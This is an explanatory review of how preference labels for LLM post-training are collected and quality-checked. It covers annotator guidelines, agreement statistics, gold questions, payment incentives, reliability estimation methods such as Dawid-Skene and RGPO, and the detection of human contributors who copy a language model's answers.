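A reviewer can only judge a label wrong against the question the contributor was asked. *Post-training an LLM with human data* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small project, run through the online recruitment company Prolific, that trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer like a helpful pirate. The instructions asked contributors which response was more helpful, meaning more detailed, more practical and more directly useful, rather than which they preferred. Contributors who disagree are then at least answering the same question. But those who follow that wording will tend to pick longer answers, so the team can't later treat a preference for length as a contributor's mistake.

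*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the labelling guidelines of OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. The guidelines put accuracy and helpfulness first and instruct volunteers to ignore length. They also cover awkward cases: a reply that admits to not knowing the answer ranks below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. The main drawback of such rules is the time they take to develop, because many awkward cases only come up once people start labelling.

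The order of the two responses matters too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that contributors favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written the second response more often, or people may favour whatever they read last. Randomising the order separates these explanations, and the only extra work is saving the order shown. It also exposes people who always click the same side. Over 100 pairs in random order, an attentive contributor will usually choose the left-hand response between 40 and 60 times.

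Collections differ on whether to allow ties. Wang and colleagues offered six grades of preference, three in each direction, and left out a tie to discourage contributors from staying neutral. The same contributors also rated each response separately, and 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still showed a consistent preference in the comparison, which gives some support for leaving out ties. But contributors disagreed on the pairs that were really tied. After averaging three labels per pair and rounding, Wang and colleagues found that 22% of pairs had an overall preference of zero, and dropped them. Averaging can only reveal ties when each pair has several labels, so a team that buys one label per pair should offer a tie option.

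A "both bad" option lets annotators report that neither response is acceptable, which a comparison alone can't show. Wang and colleagues' seventh option was that neither response is valid. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a later dataset in the same series, from which a pair was removed if even one contributor chose this option. OpenAssistant's volunteers could mark every reply to a prompt as factually incorrect. Annotators can also use such an option to avoid a difficult comparison, so the team should track how often each person chooses it. Llama 3's developers also let annotators edit the preferred response to improve it, as Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) mention in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. Editing can make a pair of mediocre responses usable, but it takes longer, and the result is no longer purely the model's own writing.

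If contributors grade the strength of each preference, the team can drop slight preferences later. This is only worthwhile if stronger grades are more reliable. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on the HelpSteer3 labels by hiding one contributor's label at a time and keeping the cases where at least two others remained and all of them preferred the same response. The stronger the others' grades, the more often the hidden label favoured that response too. This doesn't show that a grade of 3 is worth three grades of 1, or that it corresponds to any particular probability. When the same audit compared final labels with the annotations that had produced them, without hiding any, agreement was 100% at every strength, so that comparison can't be used to measure reliability.

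Written reasons help a reviewer tell an accidental vote from a deliberate one. If someone votes for Response 1 but writes that it gets the arrival time wrong, they probably clicked the wrong button. HelpSteer3 asks for one or two sentences, which adds writing time to every comparison, so a team on a small budget might ask for reasons on only a random sample. Reasons seem less valuable as training data. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a reason before giving its verdict, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better response, while a version trained on the verdict alone scored 90.0.

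### Several contributors per pair

Collecting several labels for each pair reveals where annotators disagree. The pirate project bought five labels for each of 1,000 pairs, from 250 people, in 2 hours and 22 minutes. On average, each person made 20 comparisons in 11 minutes, or 33 seconds per comparison, which is not long to read two detailed answers. The labelling took about 46 person-hours in total, which would cost about £690 before fees at the roughly £15 an hour that the project paid for its writing task.

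The project trained on pairs that split 5–0 or 4–1 and dropped the 3–2 splits. If people are evenly divided between two responses, five of them will still split 5–0 or 4–1 in 12 cases out of 32, so this filter keeps more than a third of perfect ties. If 80% of people prefer response A, the pair passes with the right label 74% of the time and with the wrong one less than 1% of the time. Requiring unanimity would keep only 6% of ties, but also only a third of the pairs with an 80% preference. Bhatia acknowledges that dropping split pairs loses information about hard cases. The walkthrough doesn't compare the filtered pairs with the full set, so the benefit to the model is unknown. Prolific also has an interest in selling more labels.

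*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset with a separate rating for each response in a pair, used extra labels more selectively. It started with three annotators per sample and added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. Samples averaged 3.41 annotators, which suggests that about a fifth needed the extra two.

A team can judge contributors only if it records who supplied each label. HelpSteer2's vendor removed annotations from people who consistently disagreed with others. OpenAssistant's moderators could delete everything from one account, and they had a "Trollboard" that ranked volunteers by the reports and negative labels they had received. The project left deleted messages out of the training data but kept them in its database, so moderators could revisit a decision. A useful record contains a pseudonym for the contributor,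 the time, the version of the instructions, the order shown, the model behind each response and the answer before any merging. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since a long history of somebody's preferences can reveal a good deal about them.

### The rules of published collections

Several of these collections report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The version in the table penalises large disagreements more, so a four-point gap on HelpSteer2's rating scale counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

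| Collection | Contributors | Labels per pair | Reported agreement | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 volunteers | 3 rankings | — | Replies that fail peer review or that several people flag as spam |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 paid US annotators | 3–5 ratings of each response | Kappa of 0.465 at first, 0.791 at the end (helpfulness) | Pairs whose helpfulness ratings differ by more than 2 |
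| HelpSteer2-Preference | Paid annotators from the same vendor | 3–5 | Kappa of 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after | Pairs whose three closest labels span more than 2, or average to zero |
| HelpSteer3 | Independent annotators | 3–5 | — | Pairs with any "neither valid" vote, or whose three closest labels span more than 2 |
| Pirate project | 250 paid participants | 5 | Mostly unanimous or nearly so | 3–2 splits |

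The final kappas are high, but they are weak evidence that the contributors were reliable. The HelpSteer rules keep the three labels that agree best and then discard pairs where even those are far apart, which would raise agreement whatever the quality of the labels. In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness had already reached 0.706 before the last filter. Clearer guidelines probably explain some of the rise, but by then the team was also keeping only the closest three ratings and removing contributors with low agreement. The vendor and the researchers eventually excluded about half of all annotations. The early figures, 0.465 and 0.489, are a better guide to the agreement a new project should expect.

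*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, which has four labels for each of about 10,000 pairs. In about 39% of pairs, contributors favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste. If a rule discards the disputed pairs, the trained model may not reflect those differences.

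Whether a pair is accepted can depend on the rule used. Suppose five contributors give grades of −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3, where negative grades favour the first response and positive grades favour the second. The three closest grades, 1, 2 and 3, span exactly 2 and average 2, so the HelpSteer rules accept the pair and mark the second response as better, although two of the five contributors thought the first was much better. The pirate project would have dropped the pair as a 3–2 split.

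OpenAssistant's merged rankings can also hide disagreement. Volunteers rank two or more replies, and the project merges their rankings by Tideman's method. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people prefer one to the other. It then accepts these results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would create a circle. Suppose three volunteers rank three replies as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The method has to skip one of these results. If it skips the last, the merged ranking is A, B, C, the same as if all three volunteers had chosen that order, even though two of them put C above A. A team that turns merged rankings into DPO pairs should therefore check the individual rankings to see how much support each pair had.

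There is some evidence that careful collection produces better reward models. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model as a reward model on several datasets. It scored 88.8 on RewardBench with HelpSteer2, 79.1 with OpenAssistant's data and 73.9 with Anthropic's HH-RLHF, although HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs, less than a tenth as many as HH-RLHF. Quality control can't explain all of the difference, because HelpSteer2's responses also came from newer models and its labels are detailed ratings.

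### Gold questions and repeated items

Comparing contributors with one another doesn't separate carelessness from taste. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a simple model of effort to show why this is hard. On each comparison, a contributor either labels carefully, with probability η, or flips a coin. A careful label follows the population, so if a share p of people prefer the first response, a careful contributor chooses it with probability p:

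P(first response chosen) = η · p + (1 − η) / 2

The usual check is to have an expert label a sample of the same pairs. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response and the expert is drawn from the same population. The expert will agree with a careful contributor 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) and with one who chooses at random 50% of the time, so each comparison is very weak evidence of whether a contributor is careful. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 labels from each contributor to be reasonably reliable. A company that could afford that much expert time could have the experts label the data instead.

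Gold questions avoid the problem by using comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. To find them, Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer the first response, then pick the pairs where the estimate is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where it was most confident. Some gold questions could still have wrong answers, so they suggest that experts check the selection.

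Gold questions should also look like ordinary work. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared hidden gold questions with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option", and found that passing the hidden ones was a better sign that someone's other labels were accurate. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. Each one costs as much as an ordinary label and produces no new training pair. Because gold questions are easy by design, they catch people who aren't paying attention but not people who lack the knowledge to judge specialist questions, such as those on organic chemistry.

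The alternative is to show people some of the same comparisons again and see whether they give the same answer. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, the chance of a consistent answer is

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η · (1 − δ) / 2

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is zero, someone who is always careful is consistent every time, someone who is careful on 80% of comparisons is consistent 90% of the time, and a coin-flipper is consistent half the time. Repeats need no expert and no right answer, so they work on matters of taste. The price is one extra label for each repeat.

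Repeats can't separate indecision from carelessness, though. Someone who is always careful but has a δ of 0.1 will be consistent 95% of the time, and so will someone who has a δ of zero but flips a coin on one comparison in ten. A more serious weakness is the assumption that careless people choose at random. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response will be perfectly consistent unless the team swaps the order for the repeat. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass even if the order is swapped, and only a gold question whose correct answer is the shorter one will catch them. Using both repeats and gold questions is therefore safer than relying on either alone.

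Such checks can remove a lot of people. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which 60 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared generated images, estimating the probability of preferring X to Y and, separately, Y to X. The two estimates should add up to about 1. Only 29 workers remained after the exclusion of everyone whose estimates added up to more than 1.1 on any of four pairs. All 60 had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating was clearly not enough to ensure consistent answers. The test partly measured whether people understood probability, so a check on text comparisons may not remove half the contributors.

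### Paying for care

Contributors have little reason to change how they work unless the checks have consequences. Liu, Wang and colleagues treat this as a contract problem. The company offers a payment scheme, and the contributor weighs the pay against the effort and decides how careful to be. The company can't observe that care, only the results of n checks. It might pay a fixed bonus to anyone who is consistent on, say, 45 of 50 repeats, or an amount that rises steadily with the share of consistent answers.

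Each scheme falls short of an ideal in which the company could see how careful people are. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for the rising payment. Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore cut it to about 44% of its original size under the bonus and 25% under the rising payment. The bonus improves more slowly because contributors can ease off until they are just above the threshold, and more checks let them judge this more finely. These rates apply as the number of checks grows large, so they don't show which scheme is better with only a handful. They also depend on contributors disliking uncertain pay. If contributors cared only about their average pay, a well-chosen rising payment would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

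An annotator who flips a coin gives the same answer twice half the time, so a scheme that pays a fixed amount for each consistent repeat would pay that annotator half the maximum for no effort. It makes more sense to start extra pay above 50% consistency. Some of the pay should also depend on gold questions, because paying for consistency alone would reward annotators for adopting a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer.

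All of this is theory, supported by calculations with invented pay and effort functions. The experiment with 90 people compared types of gold question and did not compare payment schemes. Bhatia argues that fair pay brings people in quickly and keeps their effort high, but the pirate project had no lower-paid group for comparison.

OpenAssistant had no money to offer volunteers, so it gave them points and published leaderboards. It held back many of the points until other people had reviewed the work. Writers could earn more if others ranked their replies highly, and lose points if others flagged their replies as spam. This suits people who write replies, but applying it to people who compare replies would be riskier, because they could earn points by guessing what the majority will say.

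### When users write the prompts

Neither planted questions nor repeated comparisons work as checks when users label responses to their own prompts, because the platform doesn't choose the comparisons. A planted question would look nothing like the user's own requests. By the time a repeat appeared, the user would already have the response they needed and little reason to think about the choice again.

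Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. Suppose attentive users prefer the stronger model's response in a share μ of comparisons. A user with attentiveness η, which runs from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for full attention, will then choose it with probability

1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time and a user who clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time. The platform needs only each user's past choices, not planted questions or repeats.

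The same history can have more than one explanation. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive when μ is 0.6, or mostly guessing (η = 0.2) when μ is 1. The platform therefore has to estimate μ separately, and Cai and Li suggest using a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. That seems too few, because with 50 comparisons and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, while the stronger model's lead over an even split is only 10. Users also ask about different things, so someone whose questions suit the weaker model will look careless.

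The method also gives some users worse answers than the platform could have given them. A larger gap between the models makes inattentive users easier to spot, but it also makes the labels in the training data easier to predict from which model wrote the response. The pairs that always favoured Gemma carry the same risk.

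## Estimating how reliable each contributor is

Gold questions and repeated pairs use up labels that could have gone into training. A team can also estimate reliability from ordinary labels by comparing contributors who judged the same pairs. Disagreements are hard to interpret, though, because careful people also disagree about close pairs and matters of taste.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two contributors choose the same response. It flatters people when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two contributors compare a new model's responses with an old model's on 100 pairs. Each picks the new model 80 times, and they agree on 74 pairs. Two people who picked the new model 80% of the time without reading anything would agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the contributors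 used:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19

Kappa depends on how the team codes the labels. If the order on screen was random and the team codes each choice as left or right, each contributor will have chosen left about half the time. Expected agreement then falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.48, although the choices are the same. Contributors get credit under left–right coding for noticing that the new model is usually better, whereas coding by model credits them only for agreeing on the exceptions. Coding by model is therefore the stricter check on someone who recognises the new model's style and picks its response without reading further.

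Kappa compares two people who labelled the same pairs, and crowd data rarely looks like that. In MultiPref, by Huang and colleagues' count, 227 contributors supplied 41,844 labels, or about 184 each. With randomly assigned work, two of them would share only about three pairs. Krippendorff's alpha copes better with sparse data:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha calculates expected disagreement from everyone's labels pooled together, so it works with any number of contributors and any pattern of missing labels. It can also give large differences between grades more weight than small ones. In the example above, observed disagreement is 26% and expected disagreement is about 32%, so alpha is also 0.19. A team can compute alpha for a whole batch and then again without one contributor. If alpha clearly rises, that contributor's labels disagree with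 the others' more than usual.

### Close pairs and careless people

Neither statistic explains why people disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues extend their model of effort to give the probability that a contributor and an expert agree on a pair:

P(agree) = 1/2 + 2η · (p − 1/2) · (p_e − 1/2)

Here η is the share of comparisons that the contributor labels carefully, p is the probability that a careful contributor picks the first response, and p_e is the probability that the expert does. The formula multiplies effort by the clarity of the pair, so agreement falls to 50% when either is zero.

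Suppose Ana always takes care, but all her pairs split people 60–40. She will agree with the expert 52% of the time. Ben guesses on half his pairs, but all his pairs are easy ones that split people 95–5, so he will agree with the expert 70% of the time. A rule that removed everyone below 60% agreement would drop Ana and keep Ben. The team can avoid this by assigning pairs at random, or by comparing only people who worked on the same batch.

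If the expert's taste is opposed to the contributors', p and p_e fall on opposite sides of one half and the last term becomes negative. Careful contributors then agree with the expert less than half the time, so they score lower than someone who flips a coin.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but a precise estimate still takes many expert checks. On pairs where people split 70–30, estimating η with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 3,800 checks per contributor. An expert would have to redo nearly a month of work by the contributor in Liu, Wang and colleagues' example, who labels 1,000 pairs a week.

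### Counting some votes for more than others

A team that already knows how accurate its contributors are can use this to settle disputed pairs. Suppose a contributor who is right 90% of the time votes for response A, and two who are each right 60% of the time vote for B. Before seeing the votes, the team considers A and B equally likely to be better. A majority vote picks B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore

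0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

A vote from the contributor with 90% accuracy multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by 9, while a vote from either of the two with 60% accuracy multiplies them by only 1.5. It would take six contributors with 60% accuracy to outvote the one with 90%.

The answer is sensitive to the accuracies. If the first contributor were right only 70% of the time, the probability for A would drop to 0.51. The calculation also assumes that contributors make mistakes independently. If the two who chose B had copied the same source, the second vote would add no information, and the probability for A would be 0.86.

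### Learning accuracy from the votes

In practice the team knows neither the contributors' accuracies nor the right answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate both together. Huang and colleagues apply it to preference pairs in their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

RGPO turns each label into a vote for A, a vote for B or a tie. It gives every contributor a confusion matrix, a three-by-three table of how they vote when the true answer is A, B or a tie. Each row sums to one. A perfect contributor would have ones on the diagonal, while someone who avoids committing would have high values in the tie column. The method also estimates how common each true answer is across the dataset. It then proceeds as follows:

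1. Start with a rough guess at the true answers, usually the share of votes for each option.
2. Work out each contributor's confusion matrix as if those guesses were right, and update the estimate of how common each answer is.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true answer for every pair. This is the three-vote calculation above, with the estimated matrices in place of known accuracies.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

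The guesses in step 2 are probabilities, so contributors get partial credit. If the current estimate gives A a probability of 0.8, each contributor who chose A gets 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of a wrong one, and each who chose B gets the reverse. Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on a local optimum. One bad solution reverses every answer and treats everyone as mostly wrong, which fits the votes just as well. Starting from the vote shares usually avoids this reversed solution.

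RGPO then picks the most probable answer for each pair and drops the pair if that answer is a tie. A contributor's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their matrix. Someone who votes without reading would score about 0.33.

For the remaining pairs, RGPO multiplies the DPO loss by a consensus weight. It ignores tie votes and adds up the reliability scores on each side. From the two shares it calculates the entropy H, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The weight is

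weight = ½ · ( 1 + tanh( (1 − H) / λ ) )

where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with consensus. At the default λ of 1, this formula gives 0.50 for an even split and 0.88 for a unanimous vote, so a completely divided pair still has more than half the influence of an undisputed one.

If we treat the accuracies in the three-vote example as reliability scores, the pair gets a weight of 0.51. The labelling step chooses A because multiplying probabilities favours the accurate contributor, but in the weighting step B has 57% of the total reliability score because adding the scores gives that contributor much less of an advantage.

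The biggest assumption is that each pair has a true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical summary of the votes, not the one correct answer, but the arithmetic still counts departures from it as errors. A contributor who consistently prefers brief answers in a crowd that likes long ones will get a low score. If their estimated accuracy falls to 20%, their vote for A will count as evidence for B.

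Huang and colleagues also argue that the method does not unfairly penalise people who label many ambiguous pairs, because it estimates the answers and the reliabilities together. Uncertain answers do soften the penalty, but they probably don't remove it, because each contributor has one matrix for both easy and hard pairs. Ana would still tend to score below an equally careful person who labelled easier pairs.

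### What the reliability estimates added

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on only the helpfulness labels from two datasets. MultiPref has IDs for its contributors, who include ordinary annotators and experts. The version of HelpSteer2 with separate labels has 11,824 pairs but no contributor IDs. The baseline was DPO on the same data, with ties removed and every vote counted equally. All runs used LoRA, which trains small added weights instead of the full model, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each cell gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

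| Model and dataset | Before DPO | DPO, equal votes | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref | 30.3% / 36.9% | 35.6% / 43.7% | 38.3% / 46.6% |
| Qwen, MultiPref | 49.1% / 74.4% | 50.8% / 78.2% | 52.0% / 77.1% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 30.3% / 36.9% | 28.8% / 35.0% | 31.8% / 36.7% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | 49.1% / 74.4% | 44.3% / 74.8% | 46.4% / 76.9% |

RGPO beat equal votes in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 1 to 3 points. The exception was Qwen on MultiPref, where RGPO scored 1.1 points lower on Arena-Hard. On HelpSteer2, plain DPO left both models worse on AlpacaEval than before training. RGPO left Llama slightly better than before training, but Qwen 2.7 points worse.

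RGPO made a bigger difference to SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. It raised Llama's uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate after SimPO on HelpSteer2 from 12.3% to 25.6%. But the win rate was 31.6% before any preference training, so skipping that training would have been better in this case.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the new labels and the dropped ties. Llama trained on MultiPref scored 37.5% on AlpacaEval with the new labels but without the consensus weights, against 38.3% with the full method. With the weights but without the new labels, it scored 35.8%, almost the same as with plain DPO, and did slightly worse than with plain DPO on Arena-Hard.

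RGPO classes 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with 12% in each under an equal vote. On MultiPref it therefore trained on 7,424 pairs, 19% fewer than the baseline. Huang and colleagues count shorter training as another advantage of the method, but the smaller dataset explains it, since the time per epoch also fell by 19%.

Dropping the same number of pairs by a simple vote count would be a good way to test how much of the gain comes from judging contributors and how much comes from dropping disputed pairs, but Huang and colleagues don't report such a test. They compare RGPO with a filter based on contributors' own confidence ratings, which reached 36.1% on AlpacaEval and 45.2% on Arena-Hard. But that filter removed only 4% of the individual labels, so it was a much lighter intervention than RGPO.

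Some of the difference may also be noise. When Huang and colleagues varied λ from 0.5 to 3, the AlpacaEval score moved between 36.1% and 39.1% with no clear pattern, a range slightly wider than RGPO's 2.7-point gain over DPO. The highest score came at λ = 3, where the formula keeps the weights between 0.50 and 0.66 and so barely distinguishes disputed pairs from unanimous ones. The published settings list a single random seed, and repeated runs would better show how much of the gain is real.

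*RE-PO* (2025) offers some independent support. It also estimates a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 contributors by alternating updates, and reports length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates of 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and 31.8% for Mistral-7B, up from 36.7% and 28.8% with plain DPO. Across models and starting assumptions, the method rated most contributors as reliable and gave less weight to labels from the rest.

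A team should be careful about acting on individual scores. In MultiPref, RGPO's scores averaged 0.65, with most between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that most people scoring below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs. A three-by-three confusion matrix has six free numbers, and ten labels are too few to estimate them reliably. It is sensible to require a minimum number of labels before judging anyone, and to pull newer contributors' scores towards the group average.

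The HelpSteer2 scores are even harder to interpret because the dataset has no contributor IDs. Huang and colleagues instead treated each label's position in the list as a contributor, as if every first label came from one person. Scores for the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, but HelpSteer2's collectors asked for extra labels when the first three disagreed, so the later positions may contain harder pairs. The gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that estimating each contributor's reliability helps.

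### One label per pair

Dawid–Skene needs several people to label the same pair, so it can't help with users who each judge responses to their own query. Cai and Li's design pairs a stronger model with a weaker one, which lets the platform estimate a user's attentiveness, η, from their past choices. This estimate requires μ, the share of comparisons in which attentive users prefer the stronger model.

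The method estimates η for all users together. It starts with a guess at how attentiveness varies between users, then combines this guess with each user's record of choices to get a range of plausible values for that user's η. It then revises the guess to fit all the users, and repeats the process. It does not use the text of the prompts or responses.

Suppose 80% of users are attentive, with an η of 0.98, the other 20% are careless, with an η of 0.2, and μ is 0.74. In 50 comparisons, attentive users will pick the stronger model about 37 times and careless users about 27 times. A user who picks it 27 times has a 95% chance of being careless. For a user who picks it 32 times, the chance is only 24%, because that record fits both groups about equally well and most users are attentive.

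If everyone has the same μ and has made the same number of comparisons, ranking users by attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they picked the stronger model, so keeping the top 80% removes the fifth who picked it least often. This equivalence makes an imprecise μ less of a problem. In Cai and Li's simulations, replacing the true μ with a broad prior hardly changed how well the method found the more attentive half of users. Estimating attentiveness itself matters when users have histories of different lengths, or when the platform wants an absolute standard of attentiveness.

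Cai and Li could not recruit real users, so they simulated 400, each labelling about 50 pairs. For each pair, a simulated user chose the response that a 27-billion-parameter reward model scored higher with probability η, and otherwise chose at random. The responses came from Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. Cai and Li then ran DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, using either all the labels or only those from the top 80% of users. The win rates below are against the model before DPO, on UltraFeedback prompts.

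| Simulated users | All users | Top 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% very attentive, 20% mostly guessing | 63% | 67% |
| Attentiveness spread around an average of 0.75 | 58% | 64% |

Filtering helped in all eight comparisons, which covered two base models, two sets of prompts and both populations, by 1 to 8 points. But the same reward model simulated the users and judged the winners. Filtering removes random labels, so the remaining data matches that reward model's preferences more closely, and a model trained on it then scores better when judged by those same preferences. The results on MMLU, a general knowledge test that doesn't involve the reward model, were less consistent. Filtering raised the score by 0.4 to 1.2 points in the four Qwen comparisons, but lowered it in two of the four Llama ones. In the first row of the table, the share of users removed also matched the share who were careless,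 a figure that a real platform wouldn't have. Cai and Li also test other shares, and the best one depends on the population.

The strength of the two models also matters. The next table covers the population with spread-out attentiveness, and its last column shows the result if the platform could see each user's true attentiveness.

| Models that wrote the responses | μ | All users | Top 80% | True attentiveness known |
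|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are identical, attentiveness cannot be inferred, and the filter did not help. At a μ of 0.98, users are hardly necessary, since always marking the larger model's response as better would match an attentive user's label 98% of the time. The middle row is the most realistic case for a platform that wants to learn from its users.

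The attentiveness model cannot separate unusual taste from inattention. Suppose the platform assumes that a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model 80% of the time (μ = 0.8), but one user likes short answers and, after careful reading, prefers the stronger model only 60% of the time. That is 10 percentage points above an even split instead of the expected 30, so the platform will estimate the user's attentiveness at about 0.33 and will probably discard their labels. Removing such users also makes the remaining data look more uniform than the user base is.

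Cai and Li discuss ways to let μ vary. One is to group users by subject, for example by treating chemists and mathematicians separately. In a simulation with 5,000 users in two known groups, the method's estimates moved towards the correct μ for each group. Another way is to have a reward model estimate μ from each user's own pairs. Both allow for differences in what people ask about, but neither helps much with the user who likes short answers, because other chemists may prefer long ones and the reward model reflects average taste.

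### Contributors who paste in a model's answers

Some contributors will ask a language model which response is better and submit its answer. These labels can be quite good, but they defeat the purpose of paying people, since the team could have bought the same judgement directly for much less. They also pass the usual checks, because a language model can easily answer gold questions and will mostly give consistent answers to repeated pairs.

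Methods based on agreement, such as Dawid–Skene, may give the highest reliability estimates to contributors who use the same model, because those contributors agree with one another even when the model is wrong. Detectors of machine-written text can't identify them, because a choice between A and B contains no text to analyse.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for agreement between contributors that a language model's labels can't explain. They first have a model label the pairs. They then compare a contributor's answer on one pair with a peer's answers on that same pair and on a different pair that the model labelled the same way. The score is how much more often the contributor and peer agree on the same pair than on different ones.

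Suppose people prefer A in 70% of the pairs for which the model's answer is A, and B in the other 30%. Two careful contributors who always recognise the preferred response will agree on every shared pair. If we compare their answers on different pairs, they will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so each scores 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. Someone who pastes in the model's answer will choose A every time. They will agree with a careful peer 70% of the time on both shared and different pairs, so they score zero, as does someone who flips a coin.

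The method can rule out every form of cheating only if the team's own model labels account for nearly all the correlation that the cheaters' answers have with one another and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models and found that it did not hold. Two answers from the same model remained correlated even after they controlled for a third answer.

A weaker condition is enough if, on each pair, the contributor either answers honestly, guesses or copies a language model's answer. After the team controls for its own model's labels, two people's labels must have more in common than a person's and a language model's do, or than two language models' do. This condition generally held when the team and the cheaters used the same model. In the preference data, GPT-4's labels had more in common with a human's than two experts' labels had with each other, but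 the experts' labels had more in common after controlling for a separate set of GPT-4 labels. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's answer, as a deliberate attacker might.

To measure how well each method detects cheats, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of MultiPref's contributors with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine contributor scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column shows the AUC that each method fell below in the worst tenth of trials.

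| Method | Average AUC | Worst tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Same-pair minus different-pair agreement, ignoring the model's labels | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The same, allowing for the model's labels | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In their worst trials, the older methods ranked cheats above genuine contributors. The gap was smaller on three tasks of labelling offensive comments, where Dawid–Skene averaged 0.81 to 0.89 and the new method 0.85 to 0.94. Dawid–Skene also works well when few people copy a model or when they copy different models, because the copiers then don't reinforce one another.

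In these tests, the researchers computed the score with GPT-4, the same model the cheats used. A team that doesn't know which model people are using can compute the score with several candidates and take the lowest. The model doesn't always have to label every pair, since labelling half was enough to beat the version that ignores the model's labels in nearly all the settings tested. A harder problem is that GPT-4 and the other four models are several generations old. A newer model that predicts people's choices more closely would leave less agreement for the method to detect, and a genuine contributor whose choices happen to match the model's would look like a copier.

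An AUC of 0.85 means many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 200 contributors are copying, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 16 of the copiers would also flag about 48 honest people. Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, because MultiPref's original contributors may have included a few cheats, but the proportion of false alarms is too high to justify withholding pay on the score alone. The team could instead ask the people it flags for written reasons on their next few comparisons, which would at least give a reviewer some text to examine.

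## Checking individual pairs with judge models and reward models

Reliable contributors still sometimes mark the wrong response, and a user who has labelled only three pairs has given little evidence of their reliability. A team can check each pair by having a model score both responses and comparing the scores with the label. The scores conflict with the label if the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. The team then has to decide whether to drop the pair, flip its label (swap the chosen and rejected responses) or ask a person to review it.

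### How the checks work

An LLM judge is the easiest check to set up. The team asks a general-purpose language model to score both responses to a prompt. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) had GPT-4o score each response from 1 to 10. They treated the label as wrong if the rejected response scored higher, but not if the scores were equal. Checking the roughly 160,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF this way cost about $350, or a fifth of a cent per pair.

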